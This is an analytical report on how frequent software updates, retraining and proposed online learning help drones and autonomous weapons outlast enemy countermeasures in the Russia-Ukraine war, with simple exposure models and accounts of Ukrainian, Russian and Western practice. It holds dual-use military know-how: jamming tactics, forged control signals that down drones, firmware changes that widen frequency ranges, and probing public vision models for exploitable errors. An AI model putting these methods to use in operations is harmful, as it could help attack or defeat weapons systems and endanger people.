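# Rapid software updates and learning in the field as defences for drones and autonomous weapons

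## How a fixed system comes to be exploited, and what an update can change

Military drones and weapons that can find and attack a target with little or no human help both run on software. If the software never changes, an enemy can study one copy, work out a countermeasure, and use it against all the others. The countermeasure might be jamming, a decoy, camouflage or a new flight path. Armed forces try to stay ahead by changing the software often. Some researchers also want to build systems that learn while in use, though this remains mostly a proposal. Much of the public evidence about frequent software changes comes from the war in Ukraine.

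Both sides in the Russian-Ukrainian war fly huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are light aircraft, usually with four rotors, flown by pilots wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Commands travel on one radio frequency and the video returns on another. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that in 2023 the control links worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz. Each side recorded the other's frequencies and built jammers, which drown out a signal by transmitting more powerfully on the same channel. *Radio frequencies become a new frontline in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (Taran, 2025) gives the example of a 5-watt control signal under 50 watts of noise. The drones lost contact with their pilots and many crashed. The crews then changed frequency, and the drones worked again. By 2025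 the control links had spread across frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz.

The new frequencies worked because few jammers covered them, so they did not have to be otherwise better than the old ones. Each would stop working once the enemy had recorded it and brought up equipment to jam it.

*A shield against FPV drones*, in Ukrainska Pravda, describes this contest from the jammers' side. It quotes a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Istek, who leads a brigade's electronic warfare department (the people who detect, jam and deceive enemy radio equipment). After a Russian drone that they could not jam hit the unit, the soldiers examined the drone's radio chip and found that it covered 300 to 1,100 megahertz. Istek reasoned that if the Russians were flying at 700 or 900 megahertz that week, they could move to any other frequency in that range by changing the firmware, the low-level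 software that runs a device such as a radio. The unit therefore orders jammers for frequencies that nobody is using yet. To go above 1,100 megahertz, the Russians would need a different part as well as new firmware.

How long an unchanged drone lasts depends a lot on the enemy it faces. Euromaidan Press describes a Ukrainian unit whose commercial Mavic quadcopter flew for six months in 2022, scouting and dropping munitions, in an area with almost no jamming. In January 2023 the unit took much the same equipment to Huliaipole, where the Russians had jammers, and within two weeks three of its Mavics were lost or out of action. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that software does not become outdated at a fixed rate.

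### The layers of an attack drone

An enemy can learn about a drone by watching it fly and transmit, by capturing one and taking it apart, or by probing it (trying something against it or a copy and noting the reaction). What each method reveals, and whether new software can undo the damage, depends on the part of the drone.

Software can do least about a drone's airframe and sensors. Observers can measure a drone's speed and height, work out what could catch it, and learn the rest from a wreck. When a cheap Russian jet-powered drone that cruised at 260 kilometres an hour appeared in June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry sought an intact one to dismantle, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine faces new threat as Russia rolls out cheap jet-powered attack drone* (2026). An enemy can also examine a captured camera to learn how far the drone can see, and better software can extend the range of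 a poor camera only to a limited degree. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian developer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

The most effective answer to jamming is probably hardware. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it and sends commands and video along the cable, so a jammer has no radio link to attack. Molloy writes that observers first documented Russian use in March 2024. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 these drones made up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The spool is heavy and the cable snags on trees, and soldiers with shotguns have brought down drones that slowed to avoid snagging. Still, some of the adaptation in this war has come from hardware, and hardware changes are not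 always slow. The British defence institute RUSI (2025) credits the modular design of many Ukrainian drones with allowing rapid adaptation.

An opponent gains most from watching a drone's radio link. Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* describes how a Ukrainian jamming crew works. A command post detects an aircraft, signals intelligence supplies its frequency and bandwidth, and the crew picks the most suitable jammer it has. A recorded signal stays useful as long as the transmitter stays the same. Taran, who heads a school for drone operators, notes that Russian makers build Orlan, Lancet and ZALA drones in large standard batches and rarely change the transmitters, so a detector that has stored one drone's signal can recognise others of the same model. Analogue video is even worse for the pilot, because anyone with a receiver on the right frequency gets the same picture and can often tell from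 it what the drone is about to hit.

Capturing a drone reveals frequencies its radio could use but has not yet used, which listening cannot detect. In *Digits Versus Drones Dominates The Battlefield In Ukraine*, Wall describes teams of two or three Ukrainian soldiers who rush to a downed drone to find its chips. For *Що бачить російський дрон. Українська РЕБ-майстерня зчитує коди російських БпЛА*, Матюшенко visited a workshop where specialists read the code of captured Russian drones and study their design and frequencies almost without a break.

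Software alone can change much of a drone's radio link. Most FPV drones on both sides use ExpressLRS (ELRS), a free radio-control program whose source code anyone can alter. As released, it uses only frequencies that peacetime regulations allow. From 2024, a Russian volunteer group modified it to use a much wider range of frequencies, later 425 to 970 megahertz and 2.2 to 2.7 gigahertz, according to a Swedish master sergeant writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The group says it also replaced the frequency-hopping scheme, the sequence in which transmitter and receiver switch channels together, with one that is harder to imitate. In Lenta.ru's *Российские военные нашли способы обхода украинских средств РЭБ* (2026), a soldier in charge of a Russian ground-robot crew described a similar routine, in which programmers see which frequency the Ukrainians are jamming and load firmware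 for another, which takes about a week.

Moving a radio to frequencies outside the range of its chip and antenna requires new parts. *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025) reports that the Russians first used a Chinese modem at 1,300 to 1,500 megahertz, then began installing other modems for other bands. Ukrainian crews also change hardware to move their video signals. *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen's account of a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, describes engineers adding frequency converters that hide the video signal among satellite traffic. Jammers have the same limitation, since their antennas and noise generators suit particular wavelengths. This is a large part of why changing frequency helps for a while, since the jammer's crew may have to wait for new parts to counter what may have been only a software update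 on the drone.

The flight controller is the small computer that reads the sensors and drives the motors. On most FPV drones it runs another free program, Betaflight. Probing is the method that matters here, because the weakness lies in how the drone reacts. Ukrainian operators learned to forge the control signal and order a Russian drone to stop its motors in mid-air or turn upside down. Plain jamming could have a similar effect, since a drone that receives nothing from its pilot usually goes into a "failsafe" within seconds and cuts its motors. Programmers can change these reactions in the software. The Russian group lengthened the delay before the failsafe and removed the ability to switch off the motors in flight. The forged command to stop the motors no longer worked, but neither did the real pilot's once the drone was armed, and some users were hurt.

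Ukrainian firms have taken a more modest approach to the same problem. The drone maker Vyriy added a cruise-control function that holds an FPV drone on course through a short loss of signal. According to UNITED24 Media, its engineers expect about 20% more successful missions, though this is a forecast rather than a combat result.

Navigation matters most for drones that fly beyond the ground their pilots know. Schwennesen found that many short-range FPV drones carry no satellite navigation because their pilots know the landscape. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran, has relied on satellite signals, which are weak and easy to drown out or fake. A defender can test this from the ground by jamming the signals and watching whether the drone wanders off. Russia has responded by changing both hardware and software. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia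 is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reports that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each Shahed with the larger antenna. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes Gerans that navigate using stored pictures of the terrain. This method requires an onboard camera and processor, but once these are installed, preparing the drone for a new region only requires loading new pictures.

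Some drones also carry a vision model, the trained part of a machine-learning system that turns inputs such as camera images into outputs such as a target label. Drones usually use it to stay locked on a target during the last stretch of flight, after jamming has cut off the pilot. An opponent can learn how the model behaves by watching it. *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, from Euromaidan Press, reports that the Russians intercepted one Ukrainian drone's video feed and so saw its automatic lock at work. Failures are more instructive. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A defender who saw that clip had at least a hint that debris left next to a vehicle might divert the drone.

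An enemy may be able to probe a vision model without going near the drone. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) pointed out that developers often start from a public model and adapt it with a smaller set of their own images, a method called transfer learning. Anyone can download the same public model and search at leisure for images that it gets wrong. Transfer learning alters only a small part of the network, so they expected many of these weaknesses to survive in the military version, though they did not test this by experiment. They recommended rebuilding or modifying models regularly, so that an enemy who captures one system cannot count on the next behaving the same way. This requires no new hardware, since a model is a file, but somebody has to gather the images and train the replacement.

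Mission data, such as routes, maps, target positions and the terrain images a Geran steers by, is the easiest layer to change because crews load much of it afresh for each flight. It can also be the most damaging to lose. Some Russian firmware lets a pilot mask part of the on-screen display, because an enemy who intercepts the video could otherwise read the launch point from it and find the crew. Ukraine had a similar problem earlier with American Raven scout drones, whose radio links were already outdated when they arrived. By 2016 a Ukrainian military adviser was complaining that the Ravens let the enemy see Ukrainian positions, according to the Center for Public Integrity. New mission data can also sometimes beat a countermeasure without any change to the code. For example, Russian satellites locate Ukrainian jammers, and planners then draw routes around them.

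### Update, retraining and online learning

An update is any change to a fielded system's code, settings, data files or model that people make and then install, such as a new frequency table or failsafe rule. Retraining means producing a new model from new data away from the battlefield, testing it, and then installing it as an update. It deserves a separate term because the new behaviour comes from the data and nobody writes it line by line, so engineers have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

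In online learning, a system changes its model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, during use and from whatever data it encounters, with no separate release for anyone to inspect first. Software can also react to its surroundings without learning. The Ukrainian control links that Schwennesen saw can switch channels automatically under jamming, but they follow the same rule on every flight, whereas online learning would change the rule itself.

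In the public evidence, nearly all changes to fielded weapons come through updates or retraining. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to pick the target, and to modify and train the model for new surroundings. That judgement is eighteen months old, and armies have reasons to keep quiet about anything newer. But it is consistent with Schwennesen's workshop and the Swedish account of Russian firmware. In both, engineers take reports from the front, rewrite the software and send it out.

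How much an update matters also depends on how much of the targeting the weapon does itself. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Most drones with a vision lock are semi-autonomous by this definition, because the pilot chooses the target and the model only follows it. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian swarm drone that picks its own targets and can strike them without human authorisation. If those reports are right, that drone is autonomous, and an update to its vision model could change what it attacks.

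Fast change has four drawbacks. An update can break something that worked before, which engineers call a regression; the motors that Russian pilots could not switch off are a small example. An update also replaces the tested baseline, the exact version that test results, approvals and operator training were based on. The enemy gains new targets, because it can attack the channel that delivers updates or add false examples to the data a system learns from (data poisoning). Finally, a changed weapon may need another official review, which for some autonomous weapons in the United States includes approval by top Pentagon officials.

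## A simple model of when frequent updates pay

An army that frequently updates its drones accepts those drawbacks in the hope that the enemy will lose more from the changes than it does. A small model can show roughly when this is worthwhile. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

### Updates on a fixed schedule

Suppose the enemy needs L days to find a countermeasure to a drone's current version and bring it to the front. The army releases an update every U days. L is at most U, so the enemy always finishes by the time the next update arrives. The countermeasure has a probability p of still working after each update.

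If the update defeats the countermeasure, the drones fly safely for L days while the enemy starts again, and are then exposed for the remaining U − L days. If the countermeasure survives, they are exposed for all U days. On average each cycle has (1 − p)L safe days, so the share of time exposed is:

1 − (1 − p)L/U

L varies with the enemy, as the Mavic crews found at Huliaipole. If L is 14 days, drones updated every 56 days are exposed 75% of the time when no countermeasure survives an update (p = 0) and 87.5% of the time when half do (p = 0.5). With an update every 14 days, these figures fall to 0% and 50%. Engineers can measure p for a vision model by trying old attacks on the retrained version. For a radio, p depends largely on whether the enemy's jammers already cover the new frequency.

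Updating more often than the enemy can finish a countermeasure still helps if p is above zero. With weekly updates and p = 0.5, a countermeasure that takes the enemy 14 days to build must survive two updates instead of one, so exposure falls to 25%. This assumes that an update is as likely to ruin a half-finished countermeasure as a finished one.

### The cost of bad updates

Now suppose the army loses c extra drones on each exposed day, and each update has a probability q of causing harm h, also counted in drones. The harm might be a regression that crashes part of the fleet. An update buys (1 − p)L safe days on average, so it pays only if:

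c(1 − p)L > qh

With c = 10, L = 14 and p = 0.5, an update saves 70 drones. If a bad update leads to the loss of 1,000 drones, the expected loss at q = 0.05 is 50 drones, so the update is worth making. At q = 0.1 the expected loss is 100 drones, which is more than the update saves.

U does not appear in this condition, so as long as the enemy has time to finish between updates, either every update is worth making or none is. If updates are worth making, the army should make one every L days. Returns start to shrink only when updates come more often than that. The table uses the same values as above, with p = 0.5, and counts losses from exposure and bad updates together.

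| Updates | Time exposed | Drones lost in 8 weeks, q = 0.05 | Drones lost in 8 weeks, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 560 | 560 |
| Every 56 days | 87.5% | 540 | 590 |
| Every 14 days | 50% | 480 | 680 |
| Every 7 days | 25% | 540 | 940 |

At q = 0.05, updating every fortnight works best, and weekly updates do no better than one every eight weeks. At q = 0.1, the army does best not to update at all. This sensitivity is a problem because q depends on how well people test each release, and an army probably won't know whether its own figure is 5% or 10%.

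System administrators have faced much the same choice with security patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch once the cost of installing it, plus the chance that it is bad times the cost of recovery, is no more than the chance of a break-in times the cost of a break-in. In their model, the chance that a patch is bad falls with time because other users install it first and report faults. They examined 136 catalogued software flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had patches to judge, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%. This is not an estimate of q for drones, because the software was different and some revised patches may have done little damage.

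Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days, the points after which new reports of faults became noticeably rarer. They admitted that this would work much less well if everybody did it. An army that writes its own firmware has no other users to install an update first, but it can issue the update to a few units before the rest, though this leaves the other units exposed for longer.

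### Updates made in response to a countermeasure

Many of the changes in Ukraine have been answers to something the enemy did. Suppose that detecting a countermeasure, then building, testing and rolling out the answer, takes R days in all. The drones are safe for the L days that the enemy needs and exposed for the R days that the army needs, so the share of time exposed is:

R/(L + R)

If both sides take 14 days, exposure is 50%. If an official review stretches R to 73 days, exposure rises to 84%. The formula assumes that the answer always works, which is more plausible here than for a scheduled update because the programmers know what they have to defeat. If half of the answers failed and the army had to start again each time, exposure with L = R = 14 would be 67%.

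Less testing lowers R but can raise q. With the earlier figures and q = 0.05, an army that responds in 14 days loses 190 drones in each 28-day cycle, or 6.8 a day. Skipping a week of tests would cut exposure to 33%, but would reduce total losses only if q stayed below about 7%. An army with a 73-day process that caught every fault would still lose 8.4 drones a day, so a slow enough review can cause more losses than it prevents. This comparison leaves out harms that cannot be counted in drones, such as an update that makes a weapon attack the wrong people. Those harms are a large part of why states review weapons.

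If the enemy and the army both halve their times to 7 days, the army's losses rise from 6.8 drones a day to 8.6. Exposure stays at 50%, but the army issues updates twice as often and so suffers twice as many bad ones.

### FlipIt and the question of timing

The updates considered so far come at regular intervals or in reply to an attack. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) uses a game about computer security to study whether the defender should be less predictable. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can make a move to seize it at any moment, and each move carries a fixed penalty. Neither sees the other move, and a player learns who held the resource only by making a move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time. For drones, the defender's move would be an update and the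 attacker's would be a new countermeasure.

When neither player learns anything about the other's timing, moving at regular intervals from a random start beats any other schedule that has the same average rate and draws each interval independently from a fixed distribution. A defender who moves often enough can also make the attacker give up. An attacker who strikes at a random point between two defensive moves holds the resource for half of that interval on average. If an attack costs the equivalent of 10 days of control, the attacker therefore cannot profit against a defender who moves more often than every 20 days. This is a good result for the defender only if defensive moves are much cheaper than attacks.

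A regular schedule fails against an attacker who finds out when the defender last moved. The attacker moves right after each defensive move and holds the resource almost all the time, unless the defender moves often enough to make this unprofitable. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that exponentially distributed intervals remove the advantage of knowing when the defender last moved, because the chance of a move in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was. In simulations, the defender did better still, by 15% to 140%, by waiting a fixed time after each move and then a random time.

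An enemy at the front often knows when an update has arrived, because its jammer stops working. In FlipIt, this knowledge favours random timing because the attacker takes over at once. The enemy in the simple model needs L days whatever it knows, so regular updates can work better. With L = 14 and p = 0, updates exactly every 14 days leave no exposure, while exponentially distributed intervals averaging 14 days leave the drone exposed 37% of the time, because some gaps are longer than 14 days. Random timing is more useful against an enemy that already has a countermeasure and is choosing which day to reveal it.

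### Later models

*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) added the missing delay by making each attack take a random time to succeed. After one success, the attacker becomes quicker. The defender has two moves. A "take" recovers the resource but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact. A "morph" is more expensive, but it also stops any attack in progress and returns the attacker to its original speed. Moving a drone's radio to another frequency that the enemy already knows it can use is closer to a take, while introducing a new radio, or a control scheme that the enemy has not studied, is closer to a morph.

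They then asked how much morphing reduces the cost of driving a rational attacker out of the game. For many combinations of costs and speeds, it made no difference. It helped most when it cost little more than a take and slowed the attacker a lot. The best policy often jumped almost directly from never morphing to morphing as often as possible, much as it does in the simple model when qh passes c(1 − p)L. The change was more gradual when attacks were very cheap. Their measure suits a commercial hacker better than an army, which may drop one kind of jammer but is unlikely to leave the war because jamming has become expensive.

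In *Adaptive Learning Theory* (2016), Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues proposed using the same game to decide when to retrain a machine-learning model. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), the defender chooses which configuration to switch to as well as when to switch. The choice of configuration matters for drones because p depends on the particular change, and an army can look for changes that make p small.

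Several models from 2026 treat the contest as a race to patch software flaws and examine in more detail what determines R. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender must first discover a flaw, which then waits its turn for a repair team. If the team can fix μ flaws a day and γ new ones arrive, each flaw spends an average of 1/(μ − γ) days waiting and under repair. For a drone workshop that needs 7 days for each fix, the mean delay is about 23 days if a new problem arrives every 10 days on average, and 56 days if one arrives every 8. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at deciding what to fix first.

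In the model of Cosandal and colleagues, attackers also attract more attackers to a flaw, just as enemy units might share a jamming method that works. The expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the defender's rate of discovery and its spare repair capacity, μ − γ. Faster repairs therefore help little if an army takes weeks to discover why its drones are crashing. For a fixed total of discovery and repair capacity, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity.

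The same model shows that artificial intelligence can leave defenders worse off even when it speeds up both sides by the same factor. In one worked case, patching kept up but the growth in attackers overtook discovery. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which automation also brings new flaws faster. The two papers share authors, so their support for the idea is not fully independent. Yun and colleagues checked their model against more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that a minority took far longer to patch than the rest, which a single average for R would hide.

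### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an enemy that finishes a countermeasure and saves it for an important day. An enemy may also prepare several countermeasures in advance, like the Ukrainian unit that orders jammers for frequencies nobody uses yet. If one of these countermeasures already defeats the next update, L is effectively zero, and the drones are always exposed, however often the army updates them.

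*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when an attacker should use a secret way into a computer system. Using it may reveal it, but the defender may close the hole even if the attacker waits. In one example, the stakes in each period are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. If an unused method has only a 10% chance of still working in the next period, the attacker should use it at once, even for a stake of 1. If an unused method is certain to keep working, the attacker should wait for a stake of at least 4. Frequent updates may therefore also push the enemy to use up countermeasures on ordinary days instead of saving them for an offensive, a benefit that the exposure formulas leave out.

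The models also barely cover an enemy that improves with practice, though a real jamming crew that has beaten five versions of a drone will probably beat the sixth faster. In PLADD, the attacker speeds up after a success, but each morph returns it to its starting speed. *QFlip* (2019) gives one FlipIt player a program that learns from experience when to move, but practice doesn't reduce the effort each move takes.

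Some evidence from other kinds of fighting suggests that attackers speed up in this way. University of Vermont's *When Blue King Fights Red Queen* describes a study of deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The gap between the first two fatal attacks in an area helped to predict how quickly later ones would follow. If the second came 100 days after the first, the third was likely to come about two months after that. These figures measure the pace of attacks, not the time needed to invent a countermeasure. But if L shrank in the same proportion, from 14 days to about 8, an army that still took 14 days to respond would see its exposure rise from 50% to more than 60%. To keep it at 50%, the army would have to cut its response time to about 8 days.

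## How drone software is updated in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the response time R is the total time taken by many small jobs. A pilot notices a problem, a soldier in a workshop identifies the cause, somebody writes or finds a fix, and the crews receive it. A unit may handle a change of frequency itself, while a fault in the navigation code may have to go back to a manufacturer, sometimes in another country.

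### From a lost drone to a new version

The first sign of jamming usually appears on the pilot's screen. If the drone stops receiving commands while its camera still transmits, the message RXLOSS appears over the picture, as in footage of a jammed Russian drone that Ukrainska Pravda published. If the picture turns to static, a jammer is probably attacking the video link. A Ukrainian engineer told Schwennesen that Russian jammers mostly try to blind the pilot this way and do not try to take control of the drone. The workshop Schwennesen visited uses MILELRS and MILBETA, Ukrainian versions of ELRS and Betaflight, which report jamming while the drone is still flying. This helps because crews often cannot recover a crashed drone or any log stored on it.

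Crews cannot always tell from the picture whether jamming, terrain, a wrong setting or the pilot caused the loss, and they argue about it with manufacturers. Kyrylo Veres, who commands Ukraine's K-2 drone regiment, said in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) that every second manufacturer blames his pilot, so he invites them to fly the drone themselves. Taras Chmut, who runs a charity that equips the army, complained that drones their makers had tested against jamming flew in Kyiv but not at Pokrovsk.

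ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes a workshop in a Ukrainian marine brigade where one specialist assembles and solders, another looks after relays and ground equipment, and a soldier with the call sign Manuti installs firmware. He also checks the parts and firmware, corrects what he can and tests the drone before a mission.

New firmware can make a drone that flew well handle badly. A flight controller constantly compares how the drone is turning with how the pilot wants it to turn, and corrects the difference. The size of each correction depends on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Three groups of numbers, called PID settings, set how much each of these counts. Every drone has its own PID settings, and Manuti says that a drone with different firmware no longer handles properly. Even a small change therefore needs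 a test flight.

Distributing an update can be very simple. Engineers in Ukraine's International Legion reprogram incoming drones, then sort them by size, control frequency and video frequency (International Defense Legion of Ukraine, *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*). The 3rd Assault Brigade told LB.ua that it checks every drone it receives and modifies half of them, partly to suit the frequencies that work in its area.

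Manufacturers have a wider reach, but some update their drones much faster than others. According to War on the Rocks, the fast ones build in or near Ukraine, send updates over the air (by radio or network) and keep engineers in touch with front-line units. The slow ones freeze the design of a batch for months, test it on their own ranges with their own pilots, and release firmware when their internal quality checks allow. UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield* reports that the German maker STARK and IBM have presented a system for installing new software on drones in the combat zone. The presentation is evidence of the companies' plans, but not yet of how well the system works.

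Volunteers fill some of the gaps. TechRadar's *'The second life of drones'* describes ReDrone, a workshop run by activist Serhii Sternenko's foundation that refits up to 2,000 outdated drones a month. It grew out of military chat rooms. When the Russians learned to jam a drone's frequencies in one area, crews there used the chat rooms to trade it for parts or for a drone that still worked.

The state mostly buys, certifies and coordinates, while units and companies do most of the programming. Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, has encouraged jammers that target a single frequency over those that cover many. A military electronic warfare centre sets common protocols so that equipment from different makers can exchange data. The defence ministry's online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, lets brigades order the drones they want. In its first two months, twelve brigades received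 38,683 drones through it, an average of 10 days after ordering them, according to the head of the procurement agency.

Other state procedures have been slower. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that new rules in December 2024 lengthened procurement by requiring suppliers to certify their drones. The Strategist quotes a Ukrainian developer whose team waited nine months for approval of a mobile drone repair workshop, although the team had written the certification criteria.

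### How often the software changes

Many articles repeat the claim that drone technology in Ukraine needs an upgrade about every eight weeks. The figure appears in Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023), which reports similar estimates from a British air commodore and a Ukrainian reserve officer at an electronic warfare conference. Later claims range from days, in Defense Daily's *Lessons from Ukraine*, to months, in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

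| Interval | Speaker or source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, 2023, in Breaking Defense | Time between one version and the next |
| Two months | Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, 2023, in Breaking Defense | Time until a type of drone is obsolete |
| Six months in 2023, later three or less | TechRadar, on ReDrone's work | How long a frequency stays usable |
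| Seven months in 2022, four to six weeks by early 2025 | The Strategist | How long a new technology stays in service |
| Two to four weeks | A Swedish master sergeant, early 2026, for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences | Time between releases of one Russian group's firmware |
| About a week | A Russian ground-robot crew leader, 2026, in Lenta.ru | Time to prepare firmware for a new frequency |
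| 48 to 72 hours | Defense Daily | How quickly updates ought to be released |
| Several months | Maria Berlinska, head of a Ukrainian drone project, September 2026, in UNITED24 Media | Time for technology at the front to change |

These figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. For 2023 alone, they include two months for a type of drone (Kalinin), five or six months for a technology (The Strategist) and six months for a frequency (TechRadar). All of them could be right. A group can release firmware every fortnight while a frequency lasts three months, because many releases add features or fix faults rather than respond to a particular countermeasure. The figure of 48 to 72 hours is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that anyone updates that quickly.

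TechRadar and The Strategist both report that the intervals have shortened, and both seem to rely on what people at the front remember. Berlinska's figure of "several months" is the most recent, and it does not suggest that the intervals have kept getting shorter.

In the simple model, L corresponds most closely to how long a frequency works before the Russians jam it, and R includes the time to prepare new firmware. If a frequency lasts 90 days and a workshop needs a week to move its drones to another, the drones are exposed about 7% of the time. If a unit has to wait 90 days for a new batch from a state contract, its drones are exposed 50% of the time. Sternenko put the delay on such deliveries at one to six months, so some drones may arrive set to a frequency that the Russians already jam.

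### Repairs that needed new parts

Much of what soldiers call updating consists of soldering in new parts. A battalion commander with the call sign Lyutyy told LB.ua that when a brigade buys 10,000 identical drones, its crews fly perhaps a hundred successfully before the enemy finds a countermeasure. The rest sit in the warehouse until somebody pays for new transmitters and receivers. A part costs about 4,000 hryvnias (roughly $100) and a drone 20,000 to 25,000, so the repair is worth making, but the unit may have to wait for parts from China. ReDrone also mainly replaces video transmitters.

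Ukraine fell behind in fibre-optic drones when it relied on better software and Russia changed its hardware. OSW reports that Ukrainian forces had early fibre-optic models in 2023 but set the idea aside to work on vision locks. The Russians used fibre in large numbers from early 2025, and OSW counts it among the main advantages that helped them drive Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Ukrainian units received their first domestic fibre-optic drones that April. In October, OSW still thought vision locks were not ready for wide use, partly because of poor video from the drones' cameras.

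Ukraine had delivered 352,000 fibre-optic drones in about half a year by January 2026, according to the outgoing defence minister in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). An officer in one brigade said direct state supply still met only about a third of his unit's demand. About 90% of the fibre on the market comes from China, so the pace of the switch to fibre-optic drones depends more on manufacturing and imports than on programming.

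Firmware still matters for drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. The Swedish master sergeant points out that the functions that hold a drone's height and position could also keep it flying forward after someone cuts the cable.

### Western drones sent to Ukraine

American drones performed poorly in Ukraine even though their makers had the money, engineers and incentive to fix them. *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024) reports that Ukrainian officials described the drones as expensive, faulty and hard to operate. Under jamming, most of them flew off course, fell out of the sky or struggled to take off.

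Anduril, an American arms company, sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter said that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One of them said that the company had misjudged how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation would affect its flight plans. Anduril replied that its teams worked beside users every day and sent out software updates "in real time".

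Those updates do not seem to have been enough. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises Anduril's own account that Ghost needed a substantial redesign. The resulting Ghost X reached the front in December 2023. Anduril says the Ghost X met new performance standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests, but neither the company nor Ukraine has published results that would let outsiders check this.

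Anduril's Altius attack drone did worse at first. Ukraine's security service stopped using it in 2024 after it repeatedly failed under jamming, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril maintains that Altius drones have destroyed valuable targets. Britain announced a £30 million contract for more of them in March 2025, and its defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Updates may have fixed the drone by then, or the navy may fly it where there is less jamming.

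The German company Helsing has had a similar dispute over its HX-2, an attack drone that uses machine learning to find and follow targets. In January 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that Ukraine had paused further orders after problems at the front, and that some of the promised AI components were missing, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). Kyiv Post reported that, according to a German defence ministry presentation, 25% of HX-2s launched in one regiment's front-line tests. Helsing (2026) denied that Ukraine was holding off on orders, and said that the drone had passed its front-line tests and that the unit which tested it wanted more than 1,000. Helsing also cited hit rates at or near 100%, but these came from military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

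The most informative independent account is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), for which a reporter joined a crew flying Helsing's HX-2 near Pokrovsk. The crew had trouble connecting to the ground station, and then the drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt. Clouds later made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. The HX-2 hit a truck on a later flight without the reporter present. The crew had a support chat with Helsing and expected its staff to visit. The commander said that the HX-2 was still vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most other drones. Helsing said that it was adapting the HX-2 to changing Russian jamming and that too few had flown to judge the drone's performance. The company did not give DW a current hit rate.

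The same unit had earlier flown Helsing's simpler HF-1. A senior sergeant said it too performed poorly at first, but that the manufacturer responded to criticism and the drone came to hit more than half of its targets in that area. This is the clearest report of a Western drone improving in Ukraine because of feedback, but it comes from one unit, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from software. According to the German presentation, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in stock in November 2025.

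Shield AI's V-BAT, an American drone, did well without a long period of repair. In June 2024 the Ukrainians ran seven jammers against it for two days and it kept flying, according to Ukrainian testers and a military document that Somerville cites. It carries processors and stored maps, so it can navigate without satellite signals or a pilot's commands. Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) reports that in August a V-BAT found Russian air-defence launchers far behind the front, though that account comes mainly from Shield AI's president. The V-BAT costs about $1 million, which would buy well over a thousand FPV drones at Lyutyy's prices.

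### The Russian side

The volunteer group that modified ELRS for Russian pilots began by collecting donations for their units. It named its version "TLRS" in August 2024, at version 5.2, and released the tenth version almost a year later. The Swedish master sergeant noticed that the developers knew which version still worked best in each area, so crews were evidently reporting back to them. He counted at least 25 Russian builds, of which about four were updated regularly during 2025.

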